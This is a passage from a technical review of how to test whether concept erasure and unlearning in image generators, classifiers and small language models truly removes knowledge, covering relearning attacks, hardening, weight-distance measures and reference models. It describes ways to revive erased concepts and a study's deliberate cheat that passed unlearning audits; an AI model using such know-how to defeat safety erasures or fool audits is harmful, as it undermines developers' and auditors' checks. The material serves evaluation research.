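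The order also makes it unclear whether a concept that returns at the sixth stage did so because of the images at that stage or because of the total amount of training. George and colleagues address this in a separate test by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the erased model on one concept alone and counting the passes, up to 91, before the CLIP score reaches its threshold. A tester can also reverse the sequence. If the concept returns after training on only piano keyboards and yoga mats, those images can hardly have supplied it.

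The clearest case of unrelated training comes from research on deleting single training images. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 photographs one by one from a generator of celebrity faces, never using a photograph again after deleting it. They counted a photograph as forgotten if a copy detector scored the model's attempt to reproduce it below 0.7. Of the photographs forgotten right after their deletion, the model could reproduce 7.9% again by the end of the sequence with the method SISS, 49.8% with ReTrack and 53.9% with EraseDiff.

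Later deletions of other faces cannot have supplied a particular photograph. This generator takes no prompts, so the attempt to reproduce a photograph presumably starts from a noisy copy of it, which supplies part of the answer. But that help is the same in both tests, and the attempt failed immediately after the deletion, so the difference in results must come from the weights. Testing photographs the generator had never seen would show how much an undamaged denoiser can restore from the noisy copy alone.

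Kim and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that a tester could measure before any further training. With the weights frozen after a deletion, they search for a slightly altered version of the deleted image that the model denoises more easily, and calculate how much the denoising loss $L$ falls as a share of its starting value:

$$\text{recovery accessibility} = \max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{L(0) - L(\hat\delta)}{\max\{L(0),\,\eta\}}\right\}$$

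Here $\hat\delta$ is the best small alteration that the search finds, and $\eta$ only prevents division by a number close to zero. Photographs that later came back tended to have higher scores. In a random pair of one photograph that came back and one that did not, the one that came back had the higher score in 67% to 75% of cases, depending on the deletion method. The score is useful for comparing groups of images but too weak to predict whether a single image will come back. Nobody seems to have tried it on erased concepts, where there is no single image to alter.

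### Two studies of the same models

Aladawi and colleagues repeated the revival test with the same base model, the same image generator for the training pictures and the same double threshold. They ran ten stages in order of increasing distance and labelled the checkpoints C0 to C9. After ESD-u, golf balls returned at C1 and Van Gogh's style at C6. After ESD-x, golf balls returned at C4, but Van Gogh's style did not return; its highest rate was 19%.

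The number of images behind these labels is unclear. According to the text, golf balls returned after only 50 fine-tuning images, which makes C0 the model before fine-tuning and puts C6 at 300 images. A figure caption gives C0 to C9 as 50 to 500 images, which puts C1 at 100 and C6 at 350. The difference affects an important comparison later in the paper, because a delay from C1 to C4 is a fourfold increase in images by the text's count (50 to 200) but only a 2.5-fold increase by the caption's (100 to 250).

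The two studies agree less often than their shared design would suggest:

| Erased model | George and colleagues | Aladawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, golf ball | Returns after 4 concepts | Returns at C1 |
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | Returns after 5 concepts | Returns at C6 |
| UCE, golf ball | No return (starts at 1%) | Erasure failed (starts at 80%) |
| UCE, Van Gogh | Erasure failed (starts at 31%) | No return (starts at 11%) |
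| Receler, both concepts | No return | No return |

UCE failed to erase golf balls here and in Liu and Zhang's test, but it worked for George and colleagues, who mapped golf balls to "outdoor activity". The settings therefore seem to have caused the failures, not the object, as the other two results had suggested. For ESD-u, different erasure checkpoints or fine-tuning settings could explain why golf balls returned after one stage in one case and four in another. A revival point from one checkpoint is weak evidence about the method in general, so a careful tester would erase the concept several times with different seeds.

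Aladawi and colleagues attribute the results to where each method edits the model. They say ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as ESD-u, so it can easily reverse that edit, whereas ESD-x breaks the link between word and picture, which takes more specific training to restore. This explanation fits Van Gogh but can't fully explain the results, because in *Unstable Unlearning* the celebrities erased with ESD came back almost completely, even though the edits appear to have been mainly in cross-attention.

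### When the concept does not return

UCE is the most resistant method in the celebrity test, where even training all the weights left the rate at 0.4% or below. But objects came back in more than half of the UCE models' images when Lu and colleagues used learned word vectors, and again when Liu and Zhang fine-tuned on pictures of the objects. Celebrities may behave differently from objects, but these results make it hard to conclude from UCE's resistance to resurgence that it removes concepts.

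UCE probably resists this kind of relearning because it edits each name separately, so training on portraits of Henry Cavill should not change what the model generates for "Jennifer Aniston". Suriyakumar and colleagues also suspect that the resistance comes from the direct, localised form of the edit.

A negative result in this test thus depends mainly on whether the fine-tuning happened to change the weights that carry the edit. It can also come from too little training, a detector threshold just above the observed rate, or images too far from the concept to affect those weights. A positive result on clean images means that the concept was still available in the model. The 39% return for MACE's celebrities is a lower bound on how much was available, because different images might have brought back more.

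If training on unrelated images does not bring the concept back, testers can learn more by then training the model on pictures of the concept, as Li and colleagues did for Van Gogh. If the concept stays absent after training on 500 unrelated images but returns within 20 steps on its own pictures, the edit probably resisted only the unrelated training. If the model relearns the concept no faster than a reference model that was never trained on it, the edit may well have removed the concept.

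### Hardening and what it does to the measurement

Because fine-tuning undoes so many erasures, some researchers train the erased model further to make the concept harder to relearn. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues copy the model at each training step, fine-tune the copy for a few steps on images of the erased concept, and measure how well it has learned them. They then change the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well.

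They also want the attack to damage the model. An erased model that has lost nudity still knows about skin, and such related concepts make nudity easier to relearn. So the training arranges the weights in such a way that learning the erased concept destroys what the model knows about the related ones. For one fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, the quantity they minimise is approximately

$$-\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{c}}) + \tau\,\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{c}})\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{c}})^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{k}})$$

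where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary denoising loss, $D_{\text{c}}$ holds images of the erased concept, $D_{\text{k}}$ holds images to keep, and $\zeta$ is a weight. Minimising the leading term makes the model worse at denoising the concept, which is plain erasure. The squared gradient makes each fine-tuning step less effective. The final product is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that a step that improves the model on the concept makes it worse on everything it should keep.

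Hardening can mislead a tester because it can slow the start of relearning even if the model has lost no knowledge of the concept. One step lowers the loss on the concept by about $\tau$ times the squared gradient norm. With $\tau = 0.01$ and a norm of 4, the loss falls by 0.16. If hardening cuts the norm to 1, the loss falls by only 0.01, so relearning starts sixteen times more slowly. This slowdown may also depend on the optimiser. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so a tester should run hardened models with several optimisers and learning rates.

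Aladawi and colleagues harden models with projected gradients, a much cheaper procedure. They choose a few concepts that look like the erased one, such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and record the activations $r$ that enter each layer when the model runs on their names. From these they extract the main directions, enough to cover a share $\gamma$ of the total variation (unrelated to the overlap $\gamma$ in the linear model), and build a projection matrix $P$. They then train for 100 more steps, with the ESD objective for ESD models and an ordinary denoising loss for UCE and Receler, and replace each layer's gradient $g$ by

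$$g' = g - gP$$

The projection removes the part of each update that would change the layer's response to the chosen concepts. The paper says that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the projection applies only during these 100 steps, and later fine-tuning uses ordinary gradients. Part of the benefit may therefore come from 100 extra steps of erasure. A run without projection would show how much, but the published settings of $\gamma$ range from 0.3 to 0.9 and do not include one.

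Both procedures delayed the return when Aladawi and colleagues applied them to ESD-u models:

| | ESD-u alone | With projected gradients | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, revival point | C6 | None | C7 |
| Van Gogh, highest detection rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball, revival point | C1 | C4 | None |
| Golf ball, highest detection rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |

In some cells marked "None", a substantial part of the concept still came back. The classifier found Van Gogh's style in about 5% of the ESD-u model's images before fine-tuning. Even with projected-gradient hardening, fine-tuning raised this to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold. Projected gradients also did not prevent golf balls erased with ESD-x from returning at C4 under every setting.

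Hardening took about 6 minutes with projected gradients and about 2 hours with Meta-Unlearning. Aladawi and colleagues propose using projected gradients for styles, which they believe are encoded across many layers, and Meta-Unlearning for objects. They base this on only one style and one object. The choice of look-alike concepts also mattered, since hardening with other sports balls delayed the golf ball's return only to C2.

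Hardening changes the relearning cost without necessarily changing what the model keeps, which is a problem for measuring depth. Suppose an erased model relearns golf balls in 100 steps and a never-trained reference needs 400, for savings of 75%. If the erased model needs 500 steps after hardening, its savings become −25%, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that the model knows less about golf balls than one that never saw any. For UCE and Receler models, the hardening loss in Aladawi and colleagues' procedure does not refer to the erased concept, so it cannot directly remove that concept.

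The self-destruction that Gao and colleagues build in can also make erasure look deeper than it is. If fine-tuning leaves a model unable to draw skin or faces, the model will not draw nudity either, and the detector will find none. Testing unrelated prompts both before and after fine-tuning reveals this damage. Aladawi and colleagues object that the mechanism also damages the model for people who fine-tune it for legitimate reasons, because it cannot distinguish them from attackers.

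A tester who suspects hardening can run the frozen-weight tests on the model before and after the extra training, if the developer supplies both versions. If learned word vectors bring back the concept equally often in both, but the relearning cost is five times as high after the extra training, that training made the concept harder to relearn but no less available. With only the hardened version, the tester can still change the conditions that the hardening anticipated, for example by fine-tuning the text encoder instead of the denoiser or by using a much higher learning rate. If the relearning cost then drops sharply, the earlier high cost came from the hardening and is not evidence that the model had lost the concept.

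## Measuring how far the weights moved

Every relearning result depends on the tester's choices, such as the images, the learning rate and the layers to train, and hardening can also change it. Comparing the erased model's weights with the original's avoids those choices. A tester who has both files can compute the distance between the two sets of weights without generating any images. It seems plausible that a model whose weights moved further has lost more of the concept and would take longer to relearn it.

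### Five measures of the change

Let $\theta_0$ be all the weights of the original model and $\theta_e$ those of the erased one. For layer $\ell$, let $\Delta_\ell = W^e_\ell - W^0_\ell$ be the difference between the two weight matrices. The total distance $D$ and the relative distance $d_\ell$ of one layer are

$$D = \lVert\theta_e-\theta_0\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert_F^2}, \qquad d_\ell = \frac{\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert_F}{\lVert W^0_\ell\rVert_F}$$

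where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Large layers dominate $D$. If a layer with norm 40 changes by 0.8 and a layer with norm 2 changes by 0.4, the large layer supplies 80% of the squared total, although it changed by only 2% and the small one by 20%.

The rank of $\Delta_\ell$ is the number of independent directions in which the layer changed. Fine-tuning rarely leaves any direction completely unchanged, so testers can instead use the stable rank, which is $\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert_F^2$ divided by the square of the largest singular value. A difference with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction accounts for most of the change.

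For UCE, the rank follows from the equation that the method solves. Suppose it erases text vectors $c_i$ by mapping them to substitute outputs $v_i$, and let the matrix $M$ collect all the text vectors involved, erased and protected. The edit to a key or value matrix is then

$$\Delta W = \Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{erased}} (v_i - W^0 c_i)\,c_i^\top\Big] M^{-1}$$

The protected concepts enter only through $M$, so the rank of the edit cannot exceed the number of erased text vectors. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text vector has 768 values, and the largest edited matrices have 1,280 outputs. Erasing a single text vector changes all 983,040 weights of such a matrix, but 2,048 numbers fully describe the change. A rank-4 adapter on the same matrix can represent the exact reversal of this edit.

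The angle between the edit and a later fine-tuning run shows whether relearning retraces the erasure. If $\delta$ is the weight change from fine-tuning, the cosine of the angle is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\langle \delta,\; \theta_0-\theta_e\rangle}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_e\rVert}$$

The cosine between the fine-tuning update and the direction back to the original model is 1 when the weights move straight back. Two random directions among a million weights have a cosine of around 0.001, so even 0.05 is far above chance. Suppose the erased model lies at a distance of 10 from the original, and fine-tuning moves it by 4 with a cosine of 0.5. The model has moved 2 units back along the line and is still 8.7 from the original. If the concept has returned by then, it did so with most of the edit still in place.

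The last measure generates images from models on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_e + \lambda\,\theta_0, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The tester mixes the erased and original models' weights at, say, eleven values of $\lambda$ and plots the recovery rate against $\lambda$. The curve starts at the erased model's rate and ends at the original model's.

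### Two edits of the same size

A tiny linear map shows why size is a poor guide to what was lost. It takes two inputs, the names "cat" and "dog", and gives two outputs, the amount of cat and the amount of dog in the picture. Each column holds the response to one name, with the amount of cat in the top row. The original map draws what the name asks for, and A and B are two edits of it:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\\sqrt3&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

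After edit A, the model responds to "cat" with a strong dog output. After edit B, it responds to "cat" by steering away from cats, as a model does when it reaches the ESD target with $\eta = 1$. Both edits leave the response to "dog" unchanged, and both move the weights a distance of 2 from the original, since $\sqrt{1+3} = 2$ for A and $\sqrt{4} = 2$ for B. Both weight changes have rank 1.

But only A deletes the cat direction. The top row of $W_A$ is zero, so no input, including a learned word vector, can produce a cat. With B, feeding in the "cat" vector with its sign reversed produces a cat at full strength.

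Adding one vector to the first column undoes either edit. The vector is $(1, -\sqrt3)$ for A and $(2, 0)$ for B, and both have length 2. Someone who knows the vector can therefore reverse the real deletion as easily as the suppression. Anyone without the original map has to find the vector by training. In a full denoiser this may not take long for an edit like A, which changes only what the name produces at one layer, because the later layers may still turn the right vector into a cat.

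Interpolation can even rank the two edits in the wrong order. On the line back to the original, the response to "cat" contains an amount $\lambda$ of cat for A and $2\lambda - 1$ for B. If a detector needs an amount of 0.5, A passes at $\lambda = 0.5$ and B only at 0.75, so A looks shallower even though it deleted the direction and B kept it. The same could happen with ESD models. If their predictions changed linearly with $\lambda$, the effect of the concept's name would stay reversed until $\lambda = \eta/(1+\eta)$, which is 0.75 for $\eta = 3$. Predictions in a real network do not change linearly, but a late rise in the curve may still reflect only how hard the edit pushed away from the concept. The curve is safer for comparing several strengths of one method than for comparing methods.

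### Direction counts for more than size

Developers of erasure methods exploit the difference between size and direction to spare the concepts they want to keep. *Closed Form Concept Erasure* (2026) includes a proof of how this works. Let $P$ be the projection onto the main directions of the protected text vectors, and construct the edit so that $\Delta W P = 0$. Then for any text vector $p$,

$$\lVert \Delta W\,p \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \Delta W \rVert \,\lVert (I-P)\,p \rVert$$

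where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert$ is the largest singular value of the edit. The edit acts only on the part of $p$ that lies outside the protected directions. With an edit of size 5, a protected vector that has only 0.01 of its length outside can change by at most 0.05, while the erased concept's vector, with 0.8 outside, can change by up to 4. A large edit can be harmless to almost everything, and a small one in an unlucky direction can ruin a concept that nobody meant to touch.

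The size of the change is also a doubtful guide to which parts of a network matter. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a LessWrong post, examines a language model whose behaviour an adapter had altered. The units that the adapter changed most were not the ones that controlled the behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.167 between the two orderings. The author's personal interpretation is that the fine-tuning built no new machinery. This is one result on a different kind of model, but it gives a tester reason to doubt that the most heavily edited layer of an erased generator is where the concept was.

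A random control can show whether the direction of an edit mattered in a particular model, or only its size. The tester adds random noise to each layer of the original model, with the same norm as the edit to that layer, and generates images from the usual prompts. If the noisy model still draws cats and the erased one does not, the edit's direction caused the loss. If both fail, the edit was large enough to damage the model whatever its direction.

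### Reading the map of changed weights

A list of the layers that changed is often more useful than any total. Comparing the two files matrix by matrix produces this list. If one file stores 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit numbers, rounding alone can change a weight by up to about 0.05%, so smaller relative differences should count as no change.

A layer with unchanged weights computes the same function of its inputs as before, so it can still do whatever it could do with a picture of a cat if one reaches it. When the list of weight changes shows an edited text encoder and an unchanged denoiser, the tester knows that the edit broke the link between the concept's name and its picture but left everything downstream intact. The tester can then use the list to decide when to swap the original encoder back in and which layers are worth unlocking in a relearning run.

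The list of changed layers is weaker evidence about how an edit works. An edit outside the cross-attention layers does not always destroy the concept. ESD-u trains only layers outside cross-attention, yet it appeared to work mainly by avoidance in the tests by Lu and colleagues. An edit to cross-attention can also do more than avoid the concept, because the empty prompt passes through cross-attention too, so the edit can change the unprompted prediction.

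### Adapters that anyone can delete

When an erased model consists of the original weights plus an added module, as with Receler, its relearning cost is zero and its savings are 100%, because anyone can delete the module.

Weight distance can badly overstate the depth of an erasure done with a removable adapter if the tester merges the adapter into the weights before measuring. The merged difference for a LoRA adapter is $\frac{a}{r}BA$, whose norm the developer can make as large as they like. A strong adapter would look like a deep erasure, although it can be removed in the same few seconds as a weak one. An adapter with a nonlinear step between its matrices has no equivalent change to $W$, so the formulas do not apply to it. A tester should therefore check for removable parts before computing any distance.

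If a developer permanently merges the adapter before publication, a user who has only the merged weights cannot tell which part came from the adapter. To restore the concept, the user has to train the model or find a copy of the original. This is hardly an obstacle for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because anyone can download the original weights. Erasure protects a published model only if the original stays private. That case matters most to developers, but an outside auditor then has no original weights from which to compute a distance.

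### Bounds on how easily a concept returns

Liu and Zhang connect the size of an edit to how easily it can be reversed. In the first version of their paper, they attribute the return of concepts erased by UCE under DreamBooth to the method's "inherently moderate parameter interventions", but their tables contain no weight distances. In a later version, they add what they call reactivation bounds, which relate a concept's return to how far the weights deviate from the originals, and report that results for six erasure methods agree with these bounds.

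What a distance can bound is easiest to see in a simple case. Assume that moving the weights by one unit changes the model's predictions by at most $L$, and that the concept returns only after the predictions have changed by at least $G$. Let $\delta_{\min}$ be the smallest weight change that brings the concept back. Then

$$\frac{G}{L} \;\le\; \lVert\delta_{\min}\rVert \;\le\; D$$

The lower limit holds because no smaller change could move the predictions far enough. The upper limit holds because returning to the original weights always restores the concept. With $G = 1.2$, $L = 2$ and $D = 10$, the smallest weight change that restores the concept is between 0.6 and 10. If the developer then makes an unrelated change that doubles $D$ to 20, the upper limit also doubles, but the lower limit may stay the same.

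Under these assumptions, a short distance proves that a small weight change is enough to bring the concept back, but a long distance doesn't prove that a large change is needed. *LURE* (2026), a paper on bringing back several erased concepts at once, states a theorem that fine-tuning can recover an erased concept. The theorem has the same limitation, because restoring the original weights always recovers the concept, and a tester needs to know how small the change can be.

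The distance helps to check whether a relearning run returned the model to its original weights. Adam cannot move the weights much further than the learning rate times the number of steps times the square root of the number of weights. For the 500 steps at $10^{-6}$ in Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth test, and about 860 million weights in the denoiser, the limit is about 15. If an erased model lies 40 from the original and the concept returns within such a run, the run reached a different set of weights, nearer to the erased model, that can also draw the concept.

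Distance is unlikely to predict relearning in general, because Liu and Zhang's two fine-tuning tests ranked ESD and UCE in opposite orders. Each erased model has only one distance from the original, so a ranking by distance could match at most one of these tests. Agreement across six methods is more encouraging, but with so few methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The methods also differ in much more than how far they move the weights, including which layers they edit.

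### Evidence from image classifiers

The best evidence for using weight distance comes from research on image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget individual training images. The classifiers then labelled about 50% of the forgotten images correctly. A classifier retrained from scratch without those images also scored about 50%, presumably by generalising from the images it did see, so the unlearning looked complete by this measure.

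Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the images they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods, while the retrained classifier stayed at about 50%. The celebrity tests on image generators showed the same resurgence, but here the retrained classifier provides an exact reference because it never saw the forgotten images.

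Two properties of the weights predicted how well a classifier resisted relearning. Resistant classifiers lay further from the original classifier, and they lacked linear mode connectivity with it, meaning that performance dropped along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Siddiqui and colleagues then built unlearning methods around these properties, and the new methods resisted relearning better than earlier ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the properties on purpose changed the outcome.

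The result may not carry over to image generators. In *Unstable Unlearning*, celebrities erased with UCE hardly came back, while those erased with ESD came back almost completely. If UCE's edits are as moderate as Liu and Zhang suggest, its weights moved less than ESD's, yet its erasure held up better. This is a reason for doubt rather than a counterexample, because nobody measured how far the weights moved in those particular models. UCE also edits each name separately, which probably explains its resistance, and a distance measure doesn't capture that.

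Erasure also has less room to move the weights in a text-to-image model than in a classifier, because the model has to keep everything else it can draw and not just a limited number of classes. Erasure methods therefore try to stay close to the original model. *LURE* writes erasure as a fit to a prediction without the concept plus a penalty $\gamma\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ on the squared distance from the original weights $\theta_0$. For a single weight whose erasure loss is $h(\theta - a)^2$, the total is smallest when the weight has moved a fraction $h/(h+\gamma)$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to $a$. With $h = 1$, that is 91% of the way for $\gamma = 0.1$ and only halfway for $\gamma = 1$. The distance therefore partly reflects how strongly the developer chose to protect the rest of the model.

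*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that deliberately moves the weights far from their trained values. It repeatedly replaces part of each weight with part of a newly drawn random one, until the weights resemble those of an untrained network. If each round keeps 95% of the current weight, about 36% of the trained weight is left after 20 rounds. The stated aim is to raise the condition number, the ratio between a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, which according to the paper is typically higher at initialisation than after training. A high condition number slows training because a step small enough for the steepest direction is too small for the flattest. Relearning could therefore be delayed partly because the weights are hard to train, as with hardening, and partly because the noise has overwritten knowledge. In an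 image generator, the noise would also overwrite thousands of other concepts, and repairing them could take a great deal of training.

This can be tested directly on erased generators. The tester erases one concept with one method at several strengths and with several seeds, measures each model's distance from the original and its savings, and checks whether the two rise together. Repeating the test with other methods shows whether the same relationship holds for all of them. The tester also scores each model on unrelated prompts and, for each one, adds random noise of the same size to a copy of the original and measures that copy in the same way. If the noisy copies relearn the concept as slowly as the erased models, distance reflects general damage.

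### Practical limits

Measuring how far the weights moved requires the exact checkpoint from which the erasure started. Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 have the same architecture, so a tester can subtract the weights of one from the other without getting an error. An erased copy of v1.4 compared with v1.5 will therefore appear to have changed in every layer.

Damage to unrelated abilities increases the distance, and so does losing the concept. If two edits erase golf balls equally well but one also ruins faces, the more destructive edit has probably moved the weights further. The tester can check for such damage by comparing the distance with scores on unrelated prompts, but cannot split the distance into a part due to erasure and a part due to damage.

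Different weights can also compute the same function. In an attention layer, the match between an image position and a prompt vector is a product of a query and a key. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every product unchanged, so the model generates the same images. If both matrices have norm 10, this moves the weights by $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}$, or about 11.2. A developer could therefore make an edit look deep without erasing anything. Interpolation would reveal this, because halfway between the original and edited weights the products are only 12.5% too large and the model should still work reasonably well. But reordering a layer's internal channels, with a matching change in the next layer, also leaves the function unchanged, and there the halfway model averages unrelated channels and may fail at everything, which would look like the break that accompanied resistance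 in the classifiers.

The same ambiguity makes a retrained reference useless for this measure. Two generators trained from scratch on identical data with different seeds may end up far apart, so the distance from an erased model to a never-trained one says little about the concept. An invented concept gives a usable scale, because the original model is then a fine-tuned copy of the reference $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The tester can compute how much of the learning the edit reversed:

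$$u = \frac{\langle \theta_0-\theta_e,\; \theta_0-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}$$

An edit that exactly undoes the fine-tuning gives $u = 1$, and an edit that blocks the name by adding an unrelated change gives a value near 0. Suppose teaching the model a made-up animal moved the weights by 5, and the erasure moved them by 6, of which 1.5 was back towards the reference. Then $u$ is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so most of the change from fine-tuning is still in the weights. A relearning run on the animal would show whether the model can still use it.

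## Reading the measures together when they disagree

The measures often rank the same erasure methods in different orders. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the erased concept after each test, so a low rate suggests a deep erasure. Each study made its own checkpoints and used its own detectors, so the rates are comparable only within a study. Across studies, comparing the methods' rankings is safer.

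| Test | Study | Concepts and detector | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation direction, relative rule | Shi and colleagues | Four objects, strict cutoff for each | 81% | 51% | 80% | 53% |
| Activation direction, contrast rule | Shi and colleagues | Same | 56% | 6% | 48% | 30% |
| Learned word vector | Lu and colleagues | Ten objects and three styles, two classifiers | 66% | 32% | 71% | – |
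| Added noise, best of several images | Lu and colleagues | Same | 31% | 28% | 22% | – |
| Related or unrelated fine-tuning, highest rate | Aladawi and colleagues | Golf ball, classifier | 55% | 75% | Erasure failed | – |
| Same | Aladawi and colleagues | Van Gogh, classifier | 19% | 71% | 24% | – |
| Same, rate after the last stage | George and colleagues | Golf ball, another classifier | – | 54% | 11% | 15% |

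Among ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, ESD-u's erasure looks deepest when testers add an activation direction or learn a word vector, but ESD-u has the highest rate in every fine-tuning row. Bicycles raise the averages in the top row because all four models drew them in every image, mostly as repeated frames. Without bicycles, ESD-u's average falls to 34% and UCE's to 73%, and ESD-u's erasure still looks deepest.

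Different checkpoints and detectors cannot explain all the disagreement. Lu and colleagues ran both their tests on the same models, and UCE was the weakest of the three methods against learned vectors but the strongest against noise. The choice of blocks also matters, since ESD-u and MACE are almost level when the tester chooses blocks by the relative rule but far apart under the contrast rule.

### Where the edit sits and where the test pushes

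Much of the pattern follows from which weights each method changed. Shi and colleagues compared the weight files and found that ESD-u had changed 218 modules of the denoiser, including self-attention and residual layers, but none in cross-attention. ESD-x had changed 64 matrices, all in cross-attention. UCE and MACE had changed only the 32 key and value matrices there.

An activation direction is taken from the original model and inserted partway through the denoiser. After UCE, most of the layers that receive it are unchanged, so it probably affects them as before. After ESD-u, many of those layers have changed and may respond differently. A learned word vector also works well against UCE, which rewrites the response to particular text vectors but leaves others that can still produce the concept.

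Adding noise does not bypass UCE in the same way. UCE makes the concept's name produce the substitute's keys and values, so guidance probably pulls the latent back towards the substitute each time noise is added.

Fine-tuning acts on the weights. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ be a loss that is low while the concept stays suppressed, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\mu$ the step size. One step changes the erasure loss by roughly

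$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta-\mu g)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta)\;\approx\;-\mu\,g^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta)$$

A fine-tuning step weakens the erasure when the product $g^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ is negative. Aladawi and colleagues give the condition with the opposite sign, but a positive product would lower the erasure loss. Weights that stay frozen during fine-tuning contribute nothing to the product. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken ESD-u's edit because it changes the weights that hold the edit. UCE's edit is less exposed because it concerns a few text vectors that unrelated captions rarely use.

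This explanation does not account for the near-complete return of concepts erased with ESD in *Unstable Unlearning*. That paper used different fine-tuning images and settings from those of Aladawi and colleagues, and either difference could matter as much as the location of the edit.

Averaging the tests into one score would be a mistake, because recovering a concept is stronger evidence than failing to recover it. If a learned vector brings a concept back but unrelated fine-tuning does not, the fine-tuning result shows only that this kind of training did not recover the concept.

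### Testing the measures on models with a known history

A good measure should give the right result for a model that never learned the concept. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen-weight test on image classifiers, including one retrained without the class to be forgotten. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on the large labelled image collection ImageNet-21K, on ten classes, then used twelve methods to make it forget one of them, such as birds.

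As in SAE-Audit, a sparse autoencoder identified features specific to the class. For each picture, Jang and colleagues moved those features in the unlearned classifier towards their values in the original:

$$\hat h_j = 10\,h^{\text{orig}}_j - 9\,h^{\text{unl}}_j$$

This moves each feature by ten times the gap between the two models, so it overshoots the original model's value. A feature at 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original ends up at 10.

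The retrained classifier labelled none of the bird pictures correctly before the intervention and between 95.7% and 99.6% of them correctly afterwards, depending on the layer. For gas pumps in a second dataset, accuracy after the intervention ranged from 43.4% to 99.0%. A tester who took high recovery as proof of suppression would have to conclude that retraining only suppressed the class.

Jang and colleagues attribute the recovery to features inherited from pretraining. This is plausible because the pretraining images included birds, so their reference model had learned about birds, though not under this label. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed. The retrained model was presumably never given an example labeled "bird", so amplified features could have produced that answer partly by lowering the other nine outputs.

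Only EU-K, which resets layers and retrains them, stayed at 0% in every layer and both datasets. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion, but the reset layers may be unable to use the original model's features. Layers that were not reset could still represent birds, as the earlier layers did when Jeon and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a classifier.

The relearning tests by Siddiqui and colleagues gave the expected result for their retrained classifier, whose accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at about 50%. That classifier was trained from scratch, which may explain the difference just as well as the choice of test does. For image generators, it is therefore important to check what a reference model learned before its final training run. A reference fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set without Van Gogh has the same weakness as the retrained bird classifier.

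Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a cleaner reference for small language models. They taught each model two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained the reference the same way but without the facts to forget. They repeated this for 45 combinations of model and random seed.

They then applied a fixed standard for successful unlearning to the reference itself. A model had to show no sign of the forgotten facts, lose at most 0.5 nats on the facts to keep (a nat is a unit of prediction loss), and, after relearning the forgotten facts, end up within 0.5 nats of the model before unlearning. The reference met all three conditions in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the model before unlearning failed the condition on kept facts in 41 cases, so the limits were too strict for any model to meet reliably. Relearning itself also left a gap, which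 grew with the amount of training.

A comparison with facts that no model had learned worked much better. For each fact $i$, Yang and Yeung calculate how much the unlearned model's loss differs from that of the base model $M_0$, which learned neither set:

$$\Delta_i = \text{loss}_{\text{unlearned}}(i) - \text{loss}_{M_0}(i)$$

If the forgotten facts have clearly lower values of $\Delta$ than facts the model was never taught, the model retains some information about them. This test rejected the model before unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. The questions used new wordings. On these, models that had looked adequate on the training wordings had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, whereas two independent retrainings usually differed by less than 0.93 nats.

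The test also needs enough items to be able to give a significant result. With $m$ forgotten and $n$ never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. For four of each, it is 1/70, or 1.4%. Comparing 20 models at an overall 5% level requires a p-value below 0.25% for each model, so with four of each, no model could fail the test, however much it remembered. With 16 never-learned facts, the minimum falls to 1/4,845, which is small enough. The same approach would suit invented concepts in an image generator. A tester could teach the model four made-up animals, erase them, and compare the denoising loss on their pictures with the loss on pictures of 16 made-up animals the model never saw.

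Passing the comparison does not establish removal. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to the never-learned state. Yang and Yeung also built a cheat that lowered the model's scores for the forgotten answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, it passed every test that ran the model without training it. Inspecting the weights or code would be more likely to expose such a trick.

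### When representation measures and relearning agree

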